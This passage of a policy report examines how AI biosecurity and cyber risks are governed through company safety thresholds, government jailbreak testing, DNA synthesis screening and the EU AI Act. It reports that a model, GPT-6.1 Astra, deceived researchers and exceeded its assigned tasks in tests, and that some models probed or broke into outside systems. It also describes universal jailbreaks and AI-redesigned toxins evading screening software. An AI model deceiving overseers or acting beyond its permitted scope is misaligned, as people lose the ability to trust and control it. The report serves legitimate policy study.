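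The studies also differ in who counts as a novice, what the control group can use and how the work is scored, so their results can't be compared to identify a trend.

An exam can be repeated with a new model within hours, but it stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released more capable models. Earlier trials are even more out of date. In January 2024, OpenAI reported on a trial of 100 biology experts and students, some of whom had used GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored less than one point higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its own model was dangerous.

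The newest assessments rely largely on company tests and expert judgement. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that assessment, the model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. AISI, however, found that models still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. The 2025 trial cannot settle the question for any of these models, and a new trial would probably be out of date by the time it was published.

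Records of actual misuse provide a little evidence. Anthropic (2026) reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it had disrupted malicious uses of its models in seven areas, including biology. Only one of the cases involved its most powerful models. This may mean that the stronger safeguards on those models deter people, although Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

### The government testers

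Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, let governments assess models without relying entirely on what developers tell them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then under a different name, access to major new models before and after release. Both companies have similar arrangements with AISI.

The testers normally use a model remotely and do not receive its weights. Developers sometimes also give them versions without safeguards, or details of how the filters work, which lets them find weaknesses much faster than an attacker could. In 2025 Anthropic redesigned part of its filtering after government testers found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works for almost any forbidden question. AISI reported that December that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though they were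 getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get around the biological safeguards rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

Seven hours is little time for a terrorist group with months to prepare, though few such groups have testers as good as AISI's. Governments also have knowledge that companies cannot legally collect. In 2025 the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads helped Anthropic build a classifier that tells dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones.

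All this depends on companies' cooperation. AISI is not a regulator, and Congress has not given CAISI the power to demand a model or delay its release. A company can refuse to hand over a model, or do so only a few days before launch, leaving testers little time to find anything. The US government can still apply pressure, as it did when it asked OpenAI for time to assess GPT-5.6, but with only a request, the public has no standard for judging whether the government asked for enough.

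### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in a new model, Astra. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI paused parts of its work, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

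On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections. The framework allows such a release because a Critical rating stops development only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged its safeguards adequate less than four weeks after the pause became public.

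But on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. But in tests the model deceived researchers more often than its predecessors had, and it was more likely to go beyond its assigned task. Both tendencies become more dangerous as a model works more on its own.

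This was a costly decision, and it is the clearest case so far of a developer withholding a nearly finished model for safety reasons. However, it does little to show that thresholds work. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed deception as a subject still being researched and set no High or Critical level for it. Nobody could have predicted the decision from the published thresholds, and outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

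OpenAI was also under pressure. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which several developers disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites in OpenAI's case. OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models three days before it gave up GPT-6.1 Astra. The day after, according to *The New York Times*, staff had warned that the company supervised its tests too loosely, but executives brushed the warnings aside so as not to delay releases. The company may have acted on principle, but it also had a strong interest in appearing careful that week.

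Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which says that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks wrong. So far, developers have mostly done this voluntarily.

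### Authors and judges of their own rules

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and earns the money if the model goes on sale. It can also rewrite the threshold, and several revisions have weakened or narrowed the rules.

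| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May "adjust" its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No longer promises that its security for dangerous models will stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gives up its promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever competitors do |
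| May 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold for new weapons changes from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change eight days before it first had to apply those security rules. It said, plausibly, that the main danger came from large numbers of users with a jailbreak and that few employees could steal a model anyway, but the timing was bad.

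The February 2026 revision made a larger change. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the second list alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem right. A lone pause may achieve little, but anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that there would be competition, and a promise that lapses under competition gives little assurance in this industry.

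The newest wording has already made a difference. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models might give significant uplift to groups trying to develop new weapons but did not meet the threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under the earlier wording, they might well have met it. Anthropic says the new text better matches the danger it means to describe, and saving an expert some time is indeed different from replacing the expert. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the new text covers only replacing experts and ignores other ways a model could help. Anthropic redefined the danger less than three months before reporting that its models were below the threshold, so it cannot expect outsiders to be reassured.

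Even a good threshold also fails to protect people if the safeguards are off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. When Anthropic discovered this, it used one of its models to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 that came from neither and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company then raised its estimate of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

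Anthropic disclosed all of this itself, and The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable. Other developers may have no such gaps or may not have looked for them. An inspector could find out which, but none has the right to investigate. Leading developers promised to accept outside auditors under the September accord with President Trump, but that commitment is voluntary.

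Outside review can be useful even where the company chooses the reviewer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that does AI research. METR found that the company's argument left out the possibility that research would speed up greatly before it was fully automated. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to demand such reviews since April, but had not done so by mid-August.

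### The case for rules that companies can change

Defenders of the frameworks reply that a document companies can revise in weeks suits AI better than a statute. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have changed its lists of chemicals once in more than two decades.

Some of Anthropic's revisions corrected mistakes. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its review of the first year that staff found the deadline made them rush, and that they once missed it by three days. The company now allows more time and has dropped the fixed list of tests because the best ones change too often. If a legislature had copied the original policy into law in 2023, those requirements might still be in force.

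But speed is not a reason to let the company weaken a rule on its own. Countries that wanted to change the chemical lists had to persuade other countries, and the NIH relaxed its gene-splicing rules after it had experimental results. Anthropic needs the approval of its own board, which must consult the trust. Requiring the company to get outside consent, or even just to wait 90 days, before loosening a threshold would slow it little where speed matters, because it could still tighten its rules immediately.

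Competitors could also agree on common thresholds, which would remove much of the pressure to weaken them. Such an agreement carries a legal risk in the United States. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow down, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing them, along with Google and SpaceXAI, of violating antitrust law.

### Open-weight models

Nearly every safeguard described so far depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. An open-weight model runs on its users' computers, so the developer can apply a danger threshold only once, when deciding whether to publish the model.

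OpenAI acknowledged this in July 2025, when it delayed an open-weight model for further tests because it could not take the weights back, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports. Before publishing the model in August, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Even this copy was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. This is the right kind of test because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. But attackers will have better retraining methods in a few years, and the same weights will still be available.

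Governments can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, though usually only after release. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Open weights limit what any threshold can achieve. Suppose a company's model reaches a biological threshold in January and the company protects it perfectly. If somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model in September, the safeguards have delayed novices by only eight months. That delay could still be valuable if governments used it to stock vaccines or make dangerous materials harder to buy.

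One open release can also weaken the thresholds of companies that keep their weights secret. Once a dangerous model is free to download, a competitor can argue that its own model adds little to the existing risk. OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards relies on this kind of argument. Anthropic also allows it, but its board and the trust must approve any decision in which it plays a major part. The total risk could keep rising even if each company is right that its own release adds little.

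Developers may be able to make open-weight models safer by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, some of them from AISI, tested this by removing texts on biological threats. The model performed normally on other subjects and did not learn the missing material even through 10,000 steps of retraining on it, far more than earlier protections had withstood. The model was small, however, and could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the question.

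## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A virus designed on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, and most laboratories buy the DNA they need from specialist suppliers. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, calls this purchase the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". A supplier that checks its orders can therefore stop an attacker no matter which AI model helped with the plan, even an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards.

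Suppliers began checking orders well before AI was a concern. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Large suppliers then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening procedure. By 2025 it had 40 members from ten countries, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage Biosecurity for an Abiological Application* (Diggans, 2025).

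### How a supplier checks an order

Suppose a customer uploads a gene sequence and asks a supplier to mail the DNA. The supplier first confirms that the customer exists, works where they claim to and has a plausible reason to buy DNA. An established vaccine company passes easily, while an unknown buyer with a private address should have to answer questions.

Software then compares the order, stretch by stretch, with databases of known genes. It flags any stretch that closely resembles a *sequence of concern*, one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes one such program, the Common Mechanism, which looks for the best match between an order and regulated pathogens.

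Legitimate orders can be flagged too, because vaccine developers often order genes from dangerous viruses, and those viruses share many genes with harmless relatives. So a specialist reads the flagged order, works out what the gene does and may ask the customer about the project. The software checks orders against a list, and the specialist tries to judge their purpose. The weapons treaties also use both lists and purpose.

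Finally, the supplier ships the DNA, refuses the order or reports it to the authorities. It also keeps a record, which investigators could use if a suspicious pathogen turned up later.

### American rules tied to research money

Until 2024, the US government offered only voluntary guidance, which the health department issued in 2010 and updated in 2023. In April 2024, on the instructions of President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists with federal funding for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Like the NIH's gene-splicing guidelines, the framework relied on the government's control of research money. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* explains that suppliers vouched for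 their own compliance, with a statement on a website or a letter to the customer.

Under the framework, suppliers were to screen orders of 200 or more nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) from 26 April 2025. From 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also look for dangerous sequences from organisms not on any official list.

The second stage never began. President Trump withdrew Biden's AI order in 2025, which put the framework's legal standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to start, he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also aimed to cover research without federal funding, which accounts for about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

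The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares it with the framework. The main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurement methods, will now test the screening services, which the policy calls "screeners".

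| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Who vouches for the screening | The supplier | NIST verifies screeners; the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers |
| Shortest order screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 | 50 nucleotides |
| Machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory | Suppliers check who buys them; manufacturers should build in screening | A machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions offline |
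| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

Suppliers have to keep records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers who buy elsewhere can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, which gives administrators a strong reason to control purchasing.

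The policy takes effect in steps and reaches full force in October 2027, so most of the stricter US rule does not yet apply at the end of 2026. The policy is tied to federal grants, which someone planning an epidemic is unlikely to seek. It restrains that person only indirectly, if suppliers that want university customers decide to screen everyone else too. NTI notes that nothing requires them to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

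### Bills in Congress, and rules abroad

Only legislation can cover the whole American market. In January 2026 senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen orders. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an open letter of 3 June (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026).

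Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the two merged and passed early in the next Congress. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. The rules would cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers.

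That reach matters because American buyers account for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that foreign suppliers will apply the American standard to their other customers too.

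The European Union may adopt a general screening requirement before the United States does. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, regardless of who funds the research. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The proposal avoids the main weakness of the American policy, but 27 countries would share enforcement, and a careless supplier could look for the country with the least demanding enforcement.

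Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. It describes checks on the sequence and the buyer, with closer scrutiny for riskier orders, but it is voluntary. British researchers don't lose their funding for ignoring it, as American researchers can for ignoring their own country's rules. New Zealand's government included a screening requirement in a gene technology bill, but the bill stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

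### What the international standard leaves open

Companies that trade across borders can also refer to ISO 20688-2, a 2024 technical standard on making synthetic gene fragments, genes and whole genomes. It deals mainly with quality, such as whether customers receive the sequence they ordered, but Section 6 sets requirements for biosafety and biosecurity (Peresson, 2025, *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*). A buyer can write the standard into a contract even in a country without a screening law.

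However, two suppliers could both follow the standard and treat the same order differently. A possible third part, on how to screen sequences, is still under consideration, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. For now, suppliers largely choose their own software and list of dangerous sequences, and decide how close a match should prompt a review. ISO has no power to punish a company that chooses badly.

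### Can the software recognise AI-designed proteins?

Screening software mostly looks for similarity to known threats. AI design tools can propose proteins that differ from anything in nature, so a harmful one might not resemble a known threat. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, and ran tens of thousands of the results through four screening programs.

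The existing software could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins, and some programs did much worse than others. The team then worked with the software's makers on an update, after which the programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work like the originals.

Wittmann and colleagues handled the weakness much as security researchers handle a software flaw. They told the government and the screening industry privately and gave companies time to install the fix before publishing. They also kept the most sensitive data and code out of the article. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds this material and decides who may see how much of it, so other scientists can check the work if IBBIS approves. This is a sensible compromise, and it worked partly because there were only a few software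 makers to tell.

The experiment was done entirely on computers, so nobody knew whether the redesigned proteins would have worked. NIST later tested this with Microsoft and the supplier Twist Bioscience, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. AI-designed versions whose predicted shape resembled the original's did not necessarily keep its function, so some of the designs that escape screening would be useless to an attacker. That is reassuring only for a while, because design tools are improving. NIST has since measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven AI models and found that some models did better than others. In another project it tested about 40,000 variants in just over two months, which suggests that a government laboratory could track the tools' progress.

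### Testing the suppliers

Since August 2025, suppliers have been able to take a monthly test that NIST runs with three partner organisations. They receive 1,000 sequences and mark each one "flag" or "no flag". NIST grades 400 of the answers, half on dangerous sequences and half on harmless ones. By July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75 per cent of the dangerous sequences and had an overall accuracy of 97.88 per cent. These medians suggest that a typical supplier wrongly flagged about one harmless sequence in 100.

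Suppose a supplier whose screening has this error rate receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from a would-be attacker. It will probably catch that order, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. If each takes half an hour to review, that adds up to 500 hours a year, or about a quarter of a full-time job. Real orders may cause fewer false alarms, since most have nothing to do with pathogens.

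The pass mark allows many more false alarms. A supplier has to catch more than 95 per cent of dangerous sequences but needs an overall accuracy of only 75 per cent, so it could pass while wrongly flagging nearly 45 per cent of harmless ones. At that rate the same supplier would need 11 full-time reviewers. It would be under pressure to approve flagged orders quickly and might let a dangerous one through. NIST's new standards should therefore limit false alarms as well as misses.

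The monthly test also can't show what a supplier does after a flag. NIST got some evidence on this in 2025, when it ordered DNA with fragments of mpox and smallpox virus for work on diagnostic tests. The first supplier flagged the order and asked NIST to prove that it was a legitimate customer. NIST then placed the same order with other suppliers. Of the twelve orders, suppliers followed up on nine before providing the DNA and processed three without questions. In those three cases, the supplier may have recognised NIST as a trustworthy buyer or judged the fragments safe, although NIST also lists a lack of screening as a possible reason. Because NIST was a trustworthy buyer, the exercise reveals little about how the suppliers would have treated an impostor.

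### Suppliers that do not screen

There are more than 700 suppliers worldwide, and only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Others may screen without saying so, and the large companies that screen handle far more orders than a typical small one. China has no national screening rule, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the industry consortium. Zakaria and colleagues attribute many of the gaps in poorer countries to governments that have not yet considered screening, rather than to governments that oppose it.

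How much the gaps matter depends on what an attacker knows. Suppose that four in five suppliers screen orders, that each of those catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and that a buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen. The buyer's first order will be caught 72 per cent of the time. If suppliers only refuse the orders they catch, the buyer can try elsewhere and has about an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If they report them, the police will probably hear of the buyer after one attempt. But a buyer who knows which suppliers never screen can order from one of them, and screening by the others then offers no protection.

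IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* lists "strategic ambiguity" among its goals, alongside screening by more than 80 per cent of companies. This means that public information should leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. The new American policy makes this harder, because the health department will publish the names of approved suppliers. Researchers need that list to obey the rule, and a supplier missing from it may still screen orders. A screening law that covers every supplier would resolve the conflict better, because the list would then include every legal supplier and wouldn't help attackers find one that might let an order through.

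### Machines in the laboratory and lists that go out of date

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence. The November policy requires authorisation for each job on new machines, but it does not cover machines already in use. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised the problem of existing machines in an interview with *Science*. Old machines will eventually wear out, but AI may make them easier to misuse before then.

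The rule on length could also become outdated. Screening orders of 50 nucleotides or more is far stricter than starting at 200, but Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that a person could split an order among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless-looking part. Reports to a single authority might reveal the pattern, but only if suppliers notice something worth reporting.

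Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that technical advances in the previous six months had forced Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA screening, to change its strategy. Screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate unless someone updates them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa also write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing benchtop machines. Sentinel Bio admits that it might one day give screening a lower priority, which is notable because it has promoted screening for years.

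One proposed remedy is to put a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins when they are generated. Google DeepMind has built a prototype, SynthID Bio, that does this without impairing the proteins' function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier that found the watermark would know where an unfamiliar protein came from. But an attacker would choose a design tool that adds no watermark, so suppliers could not treat an unmarked sequence as safe. The watermark therefore seems more useful for clearing honest customers quickly than for catching attackers.

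A list that regulators can update is still much better than a fixed one. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for adding to it, so it should be able to change the list much faster than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change theirs. But the White House has made NIST's duties subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

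### Objections from suppliers and researchers

Many suppliers want a stricter law, which is unusual for a regulated industry. Twist and Ginkgo Bioworks, two prominent American companies, have endorsed screening bills. Screening requires suppliers to pay for software, databases and reviewers, and it delays some orders. Competitors that skip screening can charge less and ship faster (*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, 2026, a summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian). Requiring every supplier to screen would remove that advantage.

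Large companies would also gain because they can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a law could entrench them at the expense of small suppliers. They suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that a small company can buy the checks instead of building its own system. This would help, but a company with few orders would still pay more per order, and a few screening services might come to dominate the market.

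The main drawback for researchers is lost time. A false alarm can delay an experiment while the supplier asks for documents, and scientists at little-known institutions will probably have to do more to show that their orders are legitimate than those at Stanford. Esvelt, who supports the November policy, expects it to create a huge amount of work for universities' biosafety officers.

Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence, and that someone who obtains a live pathogen may need no synthetic DNA at all. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

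## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

DNA screening can stop an attacker at one step toward one kind of weapon. The European Union's AI Act intervenes earlier, when a company builds and sells the model. Any company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere, must look for ways the model could cause large-scale harm and reduce those risks.

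Most of the Act, which came into force in August 2024, deals with more ordinary products, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and legislators later added the chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement and has sole authority over these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

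### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as large-scale risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

One of the two ways a model can enter this category is by having high-impact capabilities. The Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so they often have to notify the Commission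 before the model exists. They can contest the presumption, but only with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Annex 13* lists what the Commission has to consider, including the model's size, its training data, the computing used, test results and the number of users.

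The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the set of covered models may change with the state of the art and as society adapts. This makes more sense for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Defenders can repair the flaws that last year's models were able to find, but a model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021.

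The chapter does not cover specialised tools. The drug-discovery software that generated 40,000 toxic molecules can do only one kind of task, so it is not a general-purpose model, and neither are most programs that design proteins.

### Counting operations

Anyone can estimate the computing used in training from two numbers that some developers publish. One is the number of parameters, another name for a model's weights. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. The usual formula is

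training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The computer does about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then roughly four more operations to calculate how to adjust the parameter to improve later predictions.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

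6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

That is nearly four times the threshold. A 70-billion-parameter version trained on the same amount of text would need about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below it. With that much text, a model reaches the threshold at about 107 billion parameters. Meta has until August 2027 to bring the large version into compliance, because the Act gives models released before August 2025 two extra years.

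A compute threshold is practical because developers know early how much compute a model will need, and nobody has to agree on how to test for dangerous abilities before deciding whether the law applies. It also spares universities and most small companies, since the Commission estimated in 2024 that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher.

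### What the count misses

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 from a model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The later training that produced R1 added comparatively little.

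Later training is one reason the count can mislead. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count all of a developer's own training, so a developer cannot escape the rules by splitting the work into stages. But a company that retrains somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third is almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the entire threshold for a new model. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that much computing.

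The count also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. Models such as R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 uses 100 times as much computing on the answer and may solve a problem that it would otherwise fail, but its training compute stays the same.

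*Distillation*, training a small model on the answers of a larger one, is even harder to capture. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, to retrain several smaller models, including one with about 32 billion parameters. If each example contained 5,000 tokens, training that model on all of them once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Even with the model's original training, the total would be well below 10²⁵. The guidelines do treat smaller variants of a company's own large model as general-purpose models, according to Technology's Legal Edge. But if a company distils a competitor's model through the competitor's public website, the competitor has done most of the computing.

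Any fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a model that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a developer could build an equally capable model without notifying anyone.

The Commission can respond without a new law. When the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt *delegated acts*, which are changes that legislators have authorised it to make. It can change the threshold or add tests of what models can do. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then normally have three months to object. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July 2026.

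Changing the threshold alone would not solve the problem. A lower threshold would cover models like R1 but also many harmless ones, while a higher one would spare smaller companies but miss more of the efficient models. Designation is the better remedy, although the Commission can designate a model only after somebody has noticed what it can do.

### Four duties and a code

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that run it from attack.

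These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice that describes how to fulfil them. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Under that chapter, developers must always assess four risks. The first is that a model could enable CBRN attacks or accidents by making a weapon much easier to obtain or much more destructive. The others are cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or shut down a model. Developers must also look for risks that the Code does not list.

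For each of the four, the developer must define *risk tiers*, based at least partly on what the model can do, and explain which level of risk it considers acceptable. At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached. Suppose a developer sets three tiers for biology. A model in the first repeats textbook knowledge, a model in the second helps a trained biologist work faster, and a model in the third guides a novice through making a virus. If tests put a new model in the second tier, the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate for that tier, with a margin for errors in the tests and for abilities that users may discover later. If it cannot, it must not release the model until the risk is acceptable.

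| Report to the AI Office | What it contains | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk tiers, planned tests and safeguards | Confirmed within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and sent within five working days after that |
| Model report | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk | By the time of release, with a possible delay of 15 working days; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
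| Incident report | What happened, the model's role and the response | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

These tiers work like the danger thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks, and the companies still write them. A signatory of the Code, such as Anthropic, can redefine a threshold, but it has to send every revision to the AI Office with an explanation, and the office can demand further safeguards.

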